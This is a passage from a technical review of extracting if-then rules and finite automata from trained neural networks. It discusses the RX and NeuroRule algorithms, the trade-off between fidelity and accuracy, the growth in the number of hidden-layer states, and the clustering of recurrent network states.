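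| 2 | 100.0% | 96.0% | 96.3% | 98.7% |
| 3 | 100.0% | 99.1% | 98.5% | 99.5% |
| 4 | 92.9% | 89.7% | 90.6% | 94.0% |
| 5 | 93.1% | 94.4% | 90.4% | 96.8% |
| 6 | 90.9% | 91.7% | 90.1% | 94.0% |
| 7 | 91.4% | 93.6% | 91.9% | 98.1% |
| 9 | 90.9% | 91.8% | 90.1% | 94.4% |

On the test data in the table, the networks did better on three functions and C4.5 on four, with a tie on Function 1. These results do not support the claim in Lu and colleagues' introduction that the extracted rules usually have a lower error rate than those from decision trees. The networks might have done better with less pruning. Their training accuracies on Functions 4 to 9 were higher before pruning and ended close to 90%, the level at which pruning stopped.

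For Functions 1, 2 and 3 the extracted rules were the same as the original functions. Function 4 was harder. It also depends on education, which has five levels from 0 to 4. For every combination of age group and education, Group A is a salary band 50,000 wide, but the position of the band varies. RX found five rules, and Lu and colleagues counted how often each was right when it put someone in Group A. These are the results for 10,000 test examples:

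| Rule for Group A | People covered | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Age 40–59, education 0–1, salary 75,000–100,000 | 239 | 100.0% |
| Age under 60, education 2–4, salary 50,000–100,000 | 1,463 | 92.3% |
| Age under 60, education 0–1, salary 50,000–75,000 | 503 | 78.3% |
| Age 60 or over, education 0–1, salary below 75,000 | 597 | 89.4% |
| Age 60 or over, education 2–4, salary 50,000–100,000 | 802 | 100.0% |

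These percentages do not count the members of Group A whom no rule covers. For example, people under 40 with education 0 or 1 belong to Group A if they earn between 25,000 and 75,000, but the rules cover them only if they earn at least 50,000. The overall accuracy follows from the definition of Function 4, because age, education and salary are uniformly distributed. The rules should wrongly include 3.1% of all people and miss 5.1%, or about 13% of Group A, which gives an accuracy of 91.8%.

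An accuracy of 91.8% is close to the pruned network's 92.9% on 1,000 test examples, where sampling error alone is about 0.8 percentage points. This agrees with the paper's statement that rule extraction preserved the network's accuracy. C4.5rules produced 20 rules for the same function. Ten of them were for Group A, and one of those ten depended on the make of a person's car.

More recent methods also work backwards through the hidden units. Trieu and Son (2026), in *xDNN(ASP)*, fit a decision tree to the last hidden layer, then treat each condition in the tree as a new true-or-false class and fit another tree to the layer before. They repeat this back to the inputs and write the result as a logic program. Their example is a small tanh network that computes exclusive-or, which outputs 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. One unit in the last hidden layer has activations of -0.44 and -0.37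 when the answer is 0, and -0.23 and 0.52 when it is 1. The tree needs only one cut, at -0.37. With the activations in the order that Trieu and Son print them, RX would also separate the two answers at any tolerance below 0.21, but the tree does not need a tolerance.

### Decision tables for credit

Function 2 is artificial, and its true rule was already known. Baesens, Setiono and colleagues (2003) applied rule extraction to three real lending data sets in *Using Neural Network Rule Extraction and Decision Tables for Credit-Risk Evaluation*. A lender that refuses an application may have to explain why, and a neural network's output alone does not explain the decision.

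Baesens and colleagues also converted the extracted rules into decision tables, which list every combination of conditions with its outcome. The rules for Function 2 look like this as a decision table:

| Salary | Under 40 | 40 to 59 | 60 or over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 25,000 | B | B | B |
| 25,000 to 50,000 | B | B | A |
| 50,000 to 75,000 | A | B | A |
| 75,000 to 100,000 | A | A | B |
| 100,000 to 125,000 | B | A | B |
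| 125,000 or more | B | B | B |

Each person falls into exactly one cell, so a gap or contradiction in the rules would be visible at once. The table also shows the roles of age and salary more clearly than the rules do, because commission no longer appears. But the table grows with every attribute. Adding five levels of education would increase it from 18 cells to 90, while a list of rules grows only if the new attribute matters.

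### When fidelity and accuracy conflict

A lender might use extracted rules to replace the network, or to understand a network that remains in use. Zhou (2004) argues in *Rule Extraction* that these purposes require different measures of success, because fidelity and accuracy can conflict. When the network misclassifies an example, rules that reproduce the mistake lose accuracy, and rules that give the true class lose fidelity. Zhou had encountered this problem with an earlier algorithm, which gave high fidelity and moderate accuracy in one configuration and the reverse in another.

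At the time, researchers judged extracted rules by four criteria that Andrews and colleagues had proposed in 1995: fidelity, accuracy, consistency and comprehensibility. Rules are consistent if those extracted after different training sessions classify examples the same way, and comprehensible if they are few and short. Zhou recommends dropping fidelity if the rules are to replace the network, which he calls rule extraction *using* neural networks. He recommends dropping accuracy if they are to explain the network, which he calls rule extraction *for* neural networks. Rules that are more accurate than the network are undesirable as an explanation because they do not show how the network works.

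Fidelity and accuracy conflict only on the examples that the network gets wrong. On all the others, rules that agree with the network are also correct, so better rules improve both measures. With two classes, perfectly accurate rules would disagree with the network on exactly its errors, and their fidelity would equal the network's accuracy. If the network is 96% accurate, rules can gain at most four percentage points of accuracy by giving up fidelity.

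Rules with perfect fidelity are exactly as accurate as the network. *NN2Rules* (2022) describes a method that achieves perfect fidelity by decomposing the whole network into a list of rules. A shorter version of the list is easier to read but less faithful, and it is also slightly less accurate than the network, so giving up fidelity does not by itself improve accuracy.

Zhou's advice is sound for choosing between sets of rules, since one has to know which measure to maximise, but it is a less convincing reason to leave a measure out of the results. If rules agree with a network on 95% of examples, a user who intends to keep the network will want to know which is right on the other 5%. The examples where the rules are right may reveal mistakes in the network, and the rest reveal mistakes in the explanation.

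#### RX checks only accuracy

After clustering, RX measures how accurate the discretised network is, but not how often it agrees with the original. Let $a$ be the accuracy of the original network and $r$ that of the discretised network or the rules. The two can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong, and they must disagree wherever exactly one is right. Hence

$$a + r - 1 \;\le\; \text{fidelity} \;\le\; 1 - |a - r|.$$

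If the original and discretised networks are both 96.3% accurate on the same 1,000 examples, fidelity can be anywhere from 92.6% to 100%. At the lower end, discretisation would have corrected all 37 of the original network's errors and introduced 37 new ones, so comparing accuracy would not reveal the difference.

On the test data for Function 2, the rules and the network must agree, because the network classified every example correctly and the rules match the function. For Function 4, accuracies of 92.9% and 91.8% are compatible with any fidelity from 84.7% to 98.9%. The range is much wider for the diabetes rules of Kamruzzaman and Islam, which were right for 294 of 384 test patients, as was the network. The two could disagree on as many as 180 patients, which would be a fidelity of 53%. Equal accuracies do not rule this out, but it is unlikely because rules derived from a network tend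 to share its errors.

NeuroRule is a data mining system designed to find accurate rules about the data. Checking accuracy is the right choice for that purpose, and a discretisation that corrects some of the network's errors is an improvement. But Setiono and Liu also argued that the rules make the network itself understandable, while judging them by accuracy, number and length. Supporting that claim requires a measure of fidelity. They could easily have measured it, because the accuracy check already computes the discretised network's predictions, and comparing them with the original network's takes no further training.

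The two purposes are still easy to confuse. The review *Rule-Extraction Methods From Feedforward Neural Networks* (2023) lists the same four criteria as Andrews and colleagues. *A Unified Approach to Extract Interpretable Rules from Tree Ensembles* (2024) finds that studies of rule extraction from large collections of decision trees compare methods by predictive performance and neglect fidelity.

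Bewley (2020), in *Am I Building a White Box Agent or Interpreting a Black Box*, extends Zhou's argument to systems that act over time, such as a program that drives a simulated car. He and his colleagues had trained decision trees to imitate several driving programs. The largest trees chose the same action as the original in more than 99.9% of unseen cases, but medium-sized trees were about twice as good at avoiding crashes. One reason the two measures can differ so much is that each action affects what happens next. A single different action can take the car into a situation that the original program never encountered, so the tree has no examples of what to do there.

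## Why the number of states grows too large, and how it is kept down

RX has to list every joint state of the hidden layer and every input pattern of each hidden unit. For Function 2 this took only 70 rows, but both lists grow exponentially with the size of the network.

### Counting joint states

A joint state combines one discrete value from each hidden unit. If unit $m$ has $D_m$ discrete values, the number of possible joint states for $h$ units is the product of these numbers. A tanh unit has at most $\lceil 2/\varepsilon \rceil$ clusters, so with the same tolerance for every unit

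$$\prod_{m=1}^{h} D_m \;\le\; \left\lceil \frac{2}{\varepsilon} \right\rceil^{h}.$$

| Tolerance | 1 unit | 3 units | 10 units |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 4 | 64 | about 1 million |
| 0.1 | 20 | 8,000 | about $10^{13}$ |
| 0.01 | 200 | 8 million | about $10^{23}$ |

Halving the tolerance roughly doubles the maximum number of clusters for one unit, but it multiplies the maximum number of joint states by about 8 for three units and by about 1,000 for ten. Kamruzzaman and Islam warn about the effect of very small tolerances on the clusters themselves, but the number of joint states can be impractical even if every unit has few clusters. For example, ten units with three clusters each have 59,049 possible joint states.

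Coarser discretisation does not solve the problem in wide layers, because even with two values per unit, a layer of 100 units has $2^{100}$, or about $10^{30}$, possible joint states.

### Possible states and states that occur

Each example produces one joint state, so the data cannot contain more joint states than examples. If three units reach the limit of 8,000 possible states, at least 7,000 of those states do not occur in a set of 1,000 examples.

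Many of the empty states may be impossible to reach. Suppose a network has two continuous inputs and ten tanh units with 20 clusters each, and each activation is assigned to the cluster with the nearest average. Tanh is strictly increasing, so the boundary between two neighbouring clusters corresponds to a fixed value of the unit's weighted sum, and therefore to a straight line in the plane of the two inputs. Each unit contributes 19 parallel lines, 190 in total. Lines from different units cross at most once, so the 45 pairs of units produce at most 45 × 19² = 16,245 crossings. The lines divide the plane into at most 1 + 190 + 16,245 = 16,436 regions, and each region is one joint state. No amount of data could produce more, although the product formula gives about $10^{13}$.

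With $k$ continuous inputs and $D$ clusters per unit, the same argument gives a limit of

$$\sum_{i=0}^{\min(k,h)} \binom{h}{i}(D-1)^i.$$

If the network has at least as many inputs as hidden units, the sum equals $D^h$, so the limit is no lower than before. The limit therefore falls most for networks with few inputs and many hidden units.

Leaving out unreachable states can also shorten the rules. One of the Function 2 rules assigns people to Group A if $\alpha_1 = -1$, $\alpha_2 = 0$ and $\alpha_3 = 0.24$. The condition on $\alpha_1$ serves only to exclude the states $(0, 0, 0.24)$ and $(1, 0, 0.24)$, which the network assigns to Group B. No person can produce either state, so the other two conditions would have been enough.

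A state that is missing from the data, and so from a table of observed states, may still be reachable. Rules fitted to the observed states will often cover such a state, because most rules mention only some of the units, but nobody has compared the class they assign to it with the network's. Running the discretised network always gives the class, but it doesn't produce a rule.

Bologna and Hayashi (2018), in *A Comparison Study on Rule Extraction from Neural Network Ensembles*, accept this limitation. Their rules match the network on every training example, but if a new example satisfies none of them, the user gets the network's answer without an explanation. Duch, Setiono and Żurada (2004), in *Computational Intelligence Methods for Rule-Based Data Understanding*, acknowledge that clustering activations on the training set is not guaranteed to find every rule, though they call the results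 for small networks encouraging.

The Good–Turing method estimates the probability that a new input lands in an unlisted state as the share of training examples that have a state of their own. These are exactly the examples whose state would disappear from the table if that one example were removed from the data. If 250 of 1,000 examples have a state of their own, the table will have no row for about a quarter of new inputs.

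### Clustering whole activation vectors

Hruschka and Ebecken used their genetic algorithm to cluster whole vectors of activations rather than each unit separately. The leader algorithm can also cluster vectors. A convenient distance between two vectors is the largest difference on any single unit.

The minimum number of clusters depends on a covering number, which is the smallest number of balls of radius $r$ that together contain a set. With this distance, a ball is a cube with sides of length $2r$. The full range of $h$ tanh units is a cube with sides of length 2, so its covering number is $\lceil 1/r \rceil^h$. For ten units and a radius of 0.1, this is 10 billion. If activations filled the whole range, any clustering method would need at least that many clusters to keep every vector within 0.1 of a representative.

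Activations usually fill much less than the full range. If they depend on $k$ continuous inputs, they lie on a surface of at most $k$ dimensions, so the covering number grows roughly as $(1/r)^k$ as the radius $r$ shrinks, regardless of the number of hidden units.

Clustering vectors with a tolerance of $2\varepsilon$ never gives more clusters than the number of joint states that occur when RX clusters each unit with a tolerance of $\varepsilon$. Two examples in the same joint state differ by at most $2\varepsilon$ on every unit, so they cannot both be leaders. Hartigan's result on doubling the threshold holds for the same reason.

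Clustering each unit separately can produce far more groups than clustering whole activation vectors. Suppose a network has ten hidden units and three kinds of examples. The first kind has an activation of -0.5 on every unit, the second has 0.5 on every unit, and the third has positive or negative values within 0.04 of zero. If the first two kinds are processed before the third and the tolerance is 0.6, each unit has two clusters, with the boundary at zero. If the signs in the third group vary independently, its examples can occupy all $2^{10}$ = 1,024 joint states, although their activations are almost identical. Clustering whole vectors gives only two clusters, because every vector in the third group is within 0.54 of both leaders.

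Vector clusters are harder to describe in terms of the inputs, because each one depends on the inputs of all the units together. They therefore lose the advantage of RX's short, separate tables.

### Too many input patterns

A hidden unit with $n$ binary inputs can receive up to $2^n$ input patterns, and RX has to find which of them produce each discrete value. Lu and colleagues remark that the rules can be long or complex even with seven inputs, which allow 128 patterns. Before pruning, each hidden unit in their Function 2 network had 86 binary inputs, not counting the constant threshold input, and so could receive up to about $8 \times 10^{25}$ patterns.

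The number of possible rules grows even faster. Duch and colleagues explain that a rule can require each input to be 1, require it to be 0, or leave it out, so $n$ inputs give $3^n$ combinations, or 59,049 for ten inputs.

Better search methods cannot remove all of this complexity. Suppose a hidden unit has ten inputs with equal weights and turns on when at least five of them are on. This condition is short to describe, but expressing it takes 252 ordinary if-then rules, one for each choice of five inputs. Towell and Shavlik therefore used rules of the form "at least M of these N conditions".

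Input patterns cannot be listed when the inputs are continuous. Setiono and Liu originally divided continuous attributes into intervals before training. *NeuroLinear* uses inequalities instead. An activation between 0.05 and 0.47 corresponds to a weighted sum between 0.05 and 0.51, because tanh is strictly increasing. One pair of inequalities on the inputs therefore describes an interval of activations, however many inputs the unit has.

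Such rules are short but hard to read. In the heart-disease network, one inequality sums seven inputs, including blood pressure and codes for the type of chest pain. Duch and colleagues compare rules like this to "mixing apples with oranges". To make the rules clearer, Setiono and Liu fixed the binary inputs and examined the conditions left on the two continuous ones, which means listing cases again. There are 48 combinations of the binary inputs (the paper gives 24, apparently omitting one input).

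In two of the four cases that Setiono and Liu present, the rules assign heart disease to every patient, which is hard to see from the combined inequality. The rules classify a patient as healthy only if blood pressure plus a multiple of the other attribute is at most 90.07 in one case and 53.95 in the other. No patient meets either condition, because the lowest blood pressure in the data is 94 and the other attribute is never negative.

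### Why no fast general method exists

Bologna and Hayashi cite a result that extracting rules from multilayer networks is NP-hard. No known algorithm solves every case of an NP-hard problem in polynomial time, and most computer scientists believe none exists.

A network can encode satisfiability, a standard NP-hard problem. The problem is to decide whether some choice of true and false values satisfies every condition in a list, such as "$x_1$ or $x_3$ is true, or $x_2$ is false". Each hidden unit can represent one condition and turn on when it is met. The output unit then predicts class A only if every hidden unit is on. If the conditions contradict each other, "always B" describes the network perfectly. An algorithm that always found the simplest exact description quickly would therefore also solve satisfiability quickly.

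Every hidden unit in this network has only two values, so a coarser tolerance would not help. The hard part is deciding whether the joint state with every unit on can occur. Telling unreachable states from merely unobserved ones is thus NP-hard in general, but easy for a small pruned network such as the one for Function 2.

Bologna and Hayashi avoid the difficulty by restricting both the network and the guarantee. Each unit in the first hidden layer receives only one attribute, and its activation function is a staircase, with 50 steps by default. The units are therefore discrete from the start, and every boundary is a threshold on a single attribute. Extraction takes polynomial time, but the rules are guaranteed to match the network only on the training examples. Across 25 classification problems, simpler rule sets tended to match the network more closely.

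### Pruning with a weight penalty

Pruning reduces both lists, since removing a hidden unit divides the number of possible joint states by that unit's number of values, and removing a binary input halves the number of patterns for the unit it fed. To make many weights small enough to delete, Lu and colleagues add a penalty to the error that training minimises:

$$\lambda_1 \sum_w \frac{\beta w^2}{1+\beta w^2} \;+\; \lambda_2 \sum_w w^2.$$

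Both sums run over all the weights in the network, and $\lambda_1$, $\lambda_2$ and $\beta$ are positive constants.

The second sum keeps weights from growing large, but by itself it would favour many small weights over a few larger ones. Replacing one weight of 1 with two weights of 0.5 lowers this sum from 1 to 0.5. The first sum has the opposite effect, because each term levels off at 1 as the weight grows, so the sum roughly counts the connections in use. With $\beta = 10$, the same replacement raises the first sum from 0.91 to 1.43. Training therefore tends to keep large weights on a few connections and shrink the others.

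The algorithm then applies the earlier test on $|vw|$ to the input connections. It also deletes a connection from a hidden unit to an output if its weight $v$ satisfies $|v| \le 4\eta_2$. This test doesn't need a product of weights because an activation never exceeds 1 in absolute value, so deleting $v$ changes the output by at most $|v|/4$. With $\eta_1 = 0.1$, $\eta_2$ can be almost 0.4, so the algorithm can delete output weights of up to about 1.6 in absolute value.

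For Function 2, pruning removed one of the four hidden units. At a tolerance of 0.6, this lowers the limit on joint states from 256 to 64. Pruning had a much greater effect on the inputs, leaving no remaining unit with more than 32 input patterns. However, it requires time for retraining and reduces training accuracy somewhat. Lu and colleagues note that a stricter accuracy requirement leaves more connections and possibly more complex rules.

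Kamruzzaman and Islam limit the number of hidden units by starting with one. They train the network until its error stops improving, and add another unit only if the error on a validation set is still too high. This is an efficient way to limit the joint states, because their number grows exponentially with the number of hidden units. They then prune the inputs as Lu and colleagues do.

### Splitting a hidden unit

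Some hidden units keep too many inputs even after pruning. Setiono (1997), in *Extracting Rules from Neural Networks by Pruning and Hidden-Unit Splitting*, describes such a unit by training another network to predict its discrete value. The procedure, which NeuroRule also includes, works as follows:

1. Give the new network the inputs of the hidden unit, a new hidden layer, and one output for each of the unit's discrete values.
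2. Label every training example with the discrete value that the unit takes on it.
3. Train and prune the new network, then cluster its activations and extract rules.
4. If a hidden unit in the new network still has too many inputs, split it in the same way.

A unit with 20 binary inputs has 1,048,576 possible input patterns. Suppose the new network needs only three hidden units, each with five binary inputs and three discrete values. Its tables then have 3 × 32 = 96 rows for the inputs and 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 rows for the joint states of the hidden units, or 123 rows in total.

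The saving depends on whether the unit's behaviour can be broken down into simpler parts. Splitting may not simplify a unit that responds when at least five of ten equally weighted inputs are on. Lu and colleagues stop splitting when the new network brings no improvement.

Splitting also adds a layer of rules and a new source of error. If each of three hidden units has a subnetwork that predicts its discrete value correctly for 98% of examples, up to 6% of examples may have at least one wrong value. Lu and colleagues did not need splitting for most of their problems, but used it for a genetic classification task with 60 attributes. Setiono reports that the method gave reasonably compact and accurate rules on data from molecular biology and signal processing.

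### Training units to use fewer values

#### Pushing activation vectors apart

One can also train the network so that its activations are easier to divide. Huynh, in *Improving Rule Extraction from Neural Networks by Modifying Hidden Layer Representation*, adds a term that rewards distance between the activation vectors of different examples:

$$E_2 = -\frac{1}{2}\sum_{p=1}^{N}\sum_{q=1}^{N}\sum_{k}(a_{pk}-a_{qk})^2.$$

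Here $a_{pk}$ is the activation of hidden unit $k$ on example $p$, and $N$ is the number of examples. The double sum equals $-N^2$ times the sum of the units' variances, so training requires only each unit's average activation, not the full double sum. Huynh's units have activations between 0 and 1, and a unit's variance is largest when half of its activations are 0 and half are 1. The term therefore pushes activations towards 0 and 1, and many units then need only two intervals.

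Huynh trained networks with and without the extra term from the same initial weights, discretised the activations with Chi2, and extracted rules. The table shows averages over 100 runs for each data set.

| Data set | Rules, without → with | Accuracy of rules, without → with | Input weights left, without → with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waveform | 70.1 → 41.7 | 85.2% → 85.5% | 53.1 → 55.3 |
| Yeast | 90.5 → 74.9 | 51.9% → 52.0% | 16.9 → 18.1 |
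| Nursery | 191.7 → 136.8 | 87.9% → 87.5% | 42.6 → 45.3 |
| Splice | 567.4 → 267.8 | 92.0% → 90.4% | 239.7 → 440.7 |

The number of rules fell by between 17% and 53%, with little change in accuracy except for a loss of 1.6 points on the splice data. The method did not help on a fifth data set, image segmentation, where accuracy fell as Huynh increased the weight of the new term to reduce the number of rules. Even the shortest of these rule sets, with about 42 rules, is long for a person to read.

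The last column shows a drawback of the extra term. Networks trained with it kept more input connections on all four data sets. On the splice data, pruning removed half of the 482 connections in the ordinary networks but only 9% in the modified ones. Huynh argues that the number of connections matters less for discrete inputs, because it does not directly determine how complex the rules are. The splice results support this, since the number of rules halved even though the networks kept far more connections.

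#### One threshold per unit

The retraining by González and colleagues, which made a single cut at zero enough for each unit, relies on a different penalty. For each tanh unit, let $\hat\rho$ be the average absolute activation over the data, and let $\rho$ be a target of 0.99. The penalty for the unit is

$$\rho\ln\frac{\rho}{\hat\rho} + (1-\rho)\ln\frac{1-\rho}{1-\hat\rho}.$$

The penalty is zero when the average equals the target, 0.07 when the average is 0.9, and 0.64 when it is 0.5. González and colleagues gradually increased the penalty's weight until accuracy began to fall, then restored the last acceptable network. With the penalty still in place, they then pruned the connections one at a time, allowing accuracy to drop by at most 1%.

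In one test, González and colleagues extracted rules using 25% of the input combinations of their logical formulas and measured accuracy on the rest. With the single cut, the rules were more accurate than C4.5 trees fitted directly to the inputs in 16 of 19 comparisons. Without retraining, rules extracted from the networks were not significantly better than C4.5.

Even when each unit has only two values, the number of possible states can be huge. For a formula with 14 inputs, the first hidden layer had 28 units, which gives about 268 million possible joint states, although only 16,384 different inputs exist. González and colleagues avoided listing the states by fitting decision trees between layers. For three of the 20 formulas, at least one experiment still failed to finish or produce a model, partly because of the limits of 24 hours and 5,000 megabytes of memory.

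The hardest formula was parity, which is true when an odd number of inputs are true. None of the methods produced rules that worked on unseen combinations of its eight inputs, and accuracy was 50% or lower. Parity is also hard to express as rules. Changing any single input changes the answer, so each rule must mention all eight, and an exact list for one class needs 128 rules.

### Whether it is still the same network

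If the altered network replaces the original, the rules extracted from it describe the system in use. The same is true of Huynh's method and Bologna and Hayashi's architecture, since both involve training a new network designed for rule extraction.

If the original network stays in use, every alteration to it can add disagreements between it and the extracted rules. Suppose pruning changes 4% of the predictions, discretisation changes 1%, and the rules differ from the discretised network on 2%. The rules may then disagree with the original network on up to 7% of examples, although they agree with the discretised network on 98%. Fidelity therefore has to be measured against the network as it was before pruning or retraining.

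Even perfect agreement on outputs would not show that two networks work in the same way inside. In one example from González and colleagues, the formula is true when inputs 1, 3 and 5 are all true, or when input 2 is true and inputs 0, 3, 4 and 5 are all false. After retraining, one hidden unit in the first layer was above its threshold exactly when input 5 was true. The rules extracted from the original network contained no such unit. Information about input 5 was spread over several units, and describing two of them took nine combinations of inputs. The claim that one unit represents input 5 is therefore true of the retrained network, but the rules from the original do not support it.

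The results for parity also depend on how the network computes its answer. The DeepRED algorithm exactly recovered the intermediate steps of a sparse network that researchers had built by hand to compute parity. González and colleagues could not repeat this with fully connected networks of the same layer sizes that had been trained to compute parity.

Splitting a hidden unit and clustering whole vectors are safer in this respect because both leave the network's weights unchanged. The resulting description of the network can still be inaccurate, but testing it against the network will reveal the errors.

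## Recurrent networks: from clustered states to finite automata

The networks described so far take in a whole example at once. A recurrent network takes in a sequence one symbol at a time, and carries its vector of hidden activations from each symbol to the next:

$$h_t = f(h_{t-1}, x_t).$$

Here $x_t$ is the symbol at step $t$, and the hidden vector $h_t$ is the network's only record of the symbols up to that point. After the last symbol, an output unit uses the hidden vector to accept or reject the string.

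A finite automaton also reads a string symbol by symbol, but it has only finitely many states. It begins in a start state, and a table gives the next state for each state and symbol. It accepts the string if it finishes in an accepting state. A set of strings is a regular language if some finite automaton accepts exactly those strings.

The strings of 0s and 1s with an even number of 1s form a regular language. Its automaton has two states, "even" and "odd", and starts in "even", which is also the accepting state. A 0 leaves the state unchanged and a 1 switches it. Parity needed 128 if-then rules when a network received eight inputs at once, but it needs only two states when the inputs arrive one at a time.

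A single tanh unit can do the same job if each symbol selects its own weight:

$$h_t = \tanh(2h_{t-1}) \text{ for a 0}, \qquad h_t = \tanh(-2h_{t-1}) \text{ for a 1}.$$

The activation starts at 0.9, and the network accepts a string if the final activation is positive. An input of 0 preserves the activation's sign, and an input of 1 reverses it. This is a very small second-order network, like those in most of the early experiments. Its weights multiply products of a hidden activation and an input, so each input symbol in effect selects its own set of weights.

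### Extracting an automaton

1. Run the network on many strings, and record the hidden vector after every symbol and whether the network would accept there.
2. Cluster the hidden vectors. Each cluster becomes a state, and the cluster of the starting vector becomes the start state.
3. For each cluster and symbol, record which cluster the next hidden vector falls into.
4. Merge equivalent states. Two states are equivalent if every possible continuation of the string gives the same answer from both.

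In the parity network, the activation is 0.9 at the start, 0.947 or -0.947 after one symbol, and 0.956 or -0.956 after two. It then settles near 0.957 or -0.957. Clustering with a tolerance of 0.02 gives three clusters.

| State | Activations | Next on 0 | Next on 1 | Accepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.9 | Q | R | yes |
| Q | 0.947 to 0.957 | Q | R | yes |
| R | -0.957 to -0.947 | R | Q | no |

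The procedure for merging equivalent states first separates the accepting states from the rejecting ones. It then splits any group whose members go to different groups on the same symbol, and repeats this until no group splits. P and Q stay together, which leaves the two-state automaton for parity. Any tolerance from 0.06 to 1.8 would have given two clusters directly.

Merging matters because a network may represent one state in several regions of its activation space. *Finite State Automata and Simple Recurrent Networks*, a 1989 study, reports that hidden patterns came to match the states of a grammar when the network had as few hidden units as possible, although a network could recognise the grammar perfectly without this match.

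### Why the tolerance matters more

In a classifier, the error from clustering passes through the output weights once. In a recurrent network, it goes back into the hidden layer with every symbol. If a step stretches distances by at most a factor $L$, an error of size $e$ becomes at most $Le$, and after $t$ steps at most $L^t e$. Replacing the hidden vector with its cluster average at every step also adds a new error each time. If each of these is at most $e$, the total after $t$ symbols is at most

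$$e\,(1 + L + \dots + L^{t-1}) = e\,\frac{1-L^t}{1-L} \qquad (L \neq 1).$$

With $L = 0.5$, the total never reaches $2e$. With $L = 1.2$, the limit is about $45{,}000e$ after 50 symbols, so an error of 0.0001 can grow to cover the whole range of a tanh unit.

Having $L$ below 1 everywhere does not help, because the states themselves then move together. If the weights in the parity network were 0.9 and -0.9 instead of 2 and -2, the activations for "even" and "odd" would be 0.18 and -0.18 after ten symbols, and 0.06 and -0.06 after twenty. The sign would still be correct in exact arithmetic, but a tolerance of 0.2 could put both activations in one cluster. A network that has to store information indefinitely must shrink distances within each state without shrinking the distance between states.

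The original weights of 2 and -2 achieve this. Near 0.957 and -0.957, each step reduces small errors to about a sixth of their size. Errors grow only when the activation is between -0.44 and 0.44. When the network reads a 0, an activation of 0.441 moves to 0.707, so an error that then lowers it by 0.266 only returns it to 0.441. The network therefore gives the right answer for strings of any length as long as no single error exceeds 0.266.

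#### Two successors for one symbol

A cluster may contain hidden vectors that go to different clusters on the same symbol, which gives the transition table two entries where an automaton has one. The conflict can take several symbols to appear. If 0.1 and -0.1 share a cluster in the parity network, a 0 takes them to 0.20 and -0.20, which may still be in one cluster, but after four 0s they are at 0.85 and -0.85.

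*On Computability, Learnability and Extractability of Finite State Machines* (2020) describes the usual solution when a cluster has several successors for the same symbol: keep the most frequent one. This gives a deterministic automaton but hides the conflict. If the chosen successor is wrong for 1% of transitions, and these errors are independent, only 37% of 100-symbol runs are free of them. The alternative is to split the cluster.

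### Dividing the range into equal intervals

*Neural Induction of Finite-State Transducers* (2026) traces the clustering of hidden states to papers that Giles and colleagues published in 1991 and 1992. They divided the activation range of each hidden unit into $q$ equal intervals, which gives $q^N$ cells for a layer of $N$ units.

The extraction algorithm explores only the cells it reaches from the network's initial hidden vector. It starts with that vector and applies every symbol to it. If a resulting vector lands in an unvisited cell, that cell becomes a state and the vector becomes its representative, to which the algorithm also applies every symbol. If the cell already has a representative, the algorithm records the transition and does not explore the new vector further. It stops when every state has a transition for every symbol. Each state has only one successor per symbol because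 the algorithm computes transitions only from the cell's representative.

Omlin and Giles (1996), in *Extraction of Rules from Discrete-time Recurrent Neural Networks*, work through an example with two units, each divided into three intervals. Only six of the nine resulting cells become states. After merging, the automaton accepts exactly the strings that do not contain 000.

#### Recovering an unknown grammar

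In *Extracting and Learning an Unknown Grammar with Recurrent Neural Networks*, Giles, Miller and colleagues tested the method on an automaton they did not know in advance. A program randomly generated the ten-state automaton and used it to label 1,000 strings. They then trained two networks with six hidden units and two with ten, and three of the four learned the training strings.

Giles and colleagues extracted an automaton for each of several values of $q$. The same ten-state automaton appeared with $q = 2$ for one of the larger networks, and with $q = 2$, 3 and 4 for the smaller one. The other values of $q$ each gave a different automaton, usually with more than 100 states. They correctly guessed that the recurring automaton was the source. It made no errors on the 65,535 strings of length 15 or less, while the networks misclassified up to about 1% of them.

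The agreement between separately trained networks is good evidence, because any set of strings of limited length has a finite automaton that fits it. That automaton can have one state for every possible beginning of a string, which here would mean 65,535 states. A ten-state automaton that is also correct on strings outside the training set has captured something more general.

#### Choosing the number of intervals

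Omlin and Giles examined the choice of $q$ more systematically. They trained 25 networks with eight hidden units on each of five training sets, all labelled by a random ten-state automaton. They then extracted automata with $q$ from 2 to 10 and discarded any that misclassified a training string. The table gives average error rates on all strings of up to 15 symbols and on 1,000 random strings of 1,000 symbols. "Smallest" means the automaton with the fewest states among those extracted from a network.

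| Training strings | Networks, up to 15 | Smallest automata, up to 15 | Networks, 1,000 | Smallest automata, 1,000 | Other automata, 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.84% | 0.01% | 4.59% | 0.02% | 4.41% |
| 700 | 1.63% | 0.10% | 7.68% | 0.92% | 6.79% |
| 300 | 9.74% | 3.21% | 25.89% | 12.39% | 24.93% |
| 100 | 38.09% | 38.19% | 47.47% | 37.38% | 40.82% |
| 50 | 57.96% | 39.53% | 60.24% | 41.70% | 40.97% |

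The smallest $q$ whose automaton fitted the training strings always gave the smallest automaton. Omlin and Giles therefore recommend starting at $q = 2$, raising it one step at a time and stopping at the first automaton that fits. RX's loop does the same with the tolerance, going from coarse to fine. Omlin and Giles's claim that the smallest automaton always did best is slightly too strong, since the averages for 100 and 50 training strings contain two small exceptions.

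These error rates compare the automata with the source grammar, so they measure accuracy rather than fidelity to the networks. With 1,000 training strings, the networks were wrong on 4.59% of the long strings and the smallest automata on 0.02%, so the two can have agreed on only about 95.4%. The automata reproduced almost none of the networks' mistakes. That is ideal for someone who wants the grammar, but the automata don't capture the networks' main failing, the gradual loss of the state over a long string.

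### Clustering during training

In *Self-Clustering Recurrent Networks* (1993), Zeng, Goodman and Smyth studied how the clusters behave on long strings. They trained second-order networks with four or five hidden units on a simple vending machine and on four of the seven Tomita languages, small regular languages that became the standard benchmark. The training strings had at most 10 to 20 symbols. The hidden vectors formed separate clusters in every case, but in 14 of 15 networks the clusters drifted together on longer strings until they were indistinguishable.

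For extraction, Zeng and colleagues used k-means instead of equal intervals and found that a large number of clusters, such as 20, was more reliable. Surplus clusters do little harm because equivalent states are merged afterwards, but a cluster that mixes two states makes the automaton wrong. This is a reason to choose a finer tolerance than for a table of joint states.

They also tried to stabilise a trained network by rounding each hidden activation to one of two values before feeding it back. Accuracy fell from 100% to 85% on the training strings and was even lower on longer strings. The threshold was 0.5 for every unit, regardless of where the clusters lay, so rounding to cluster averages might have reduced accuracy less.

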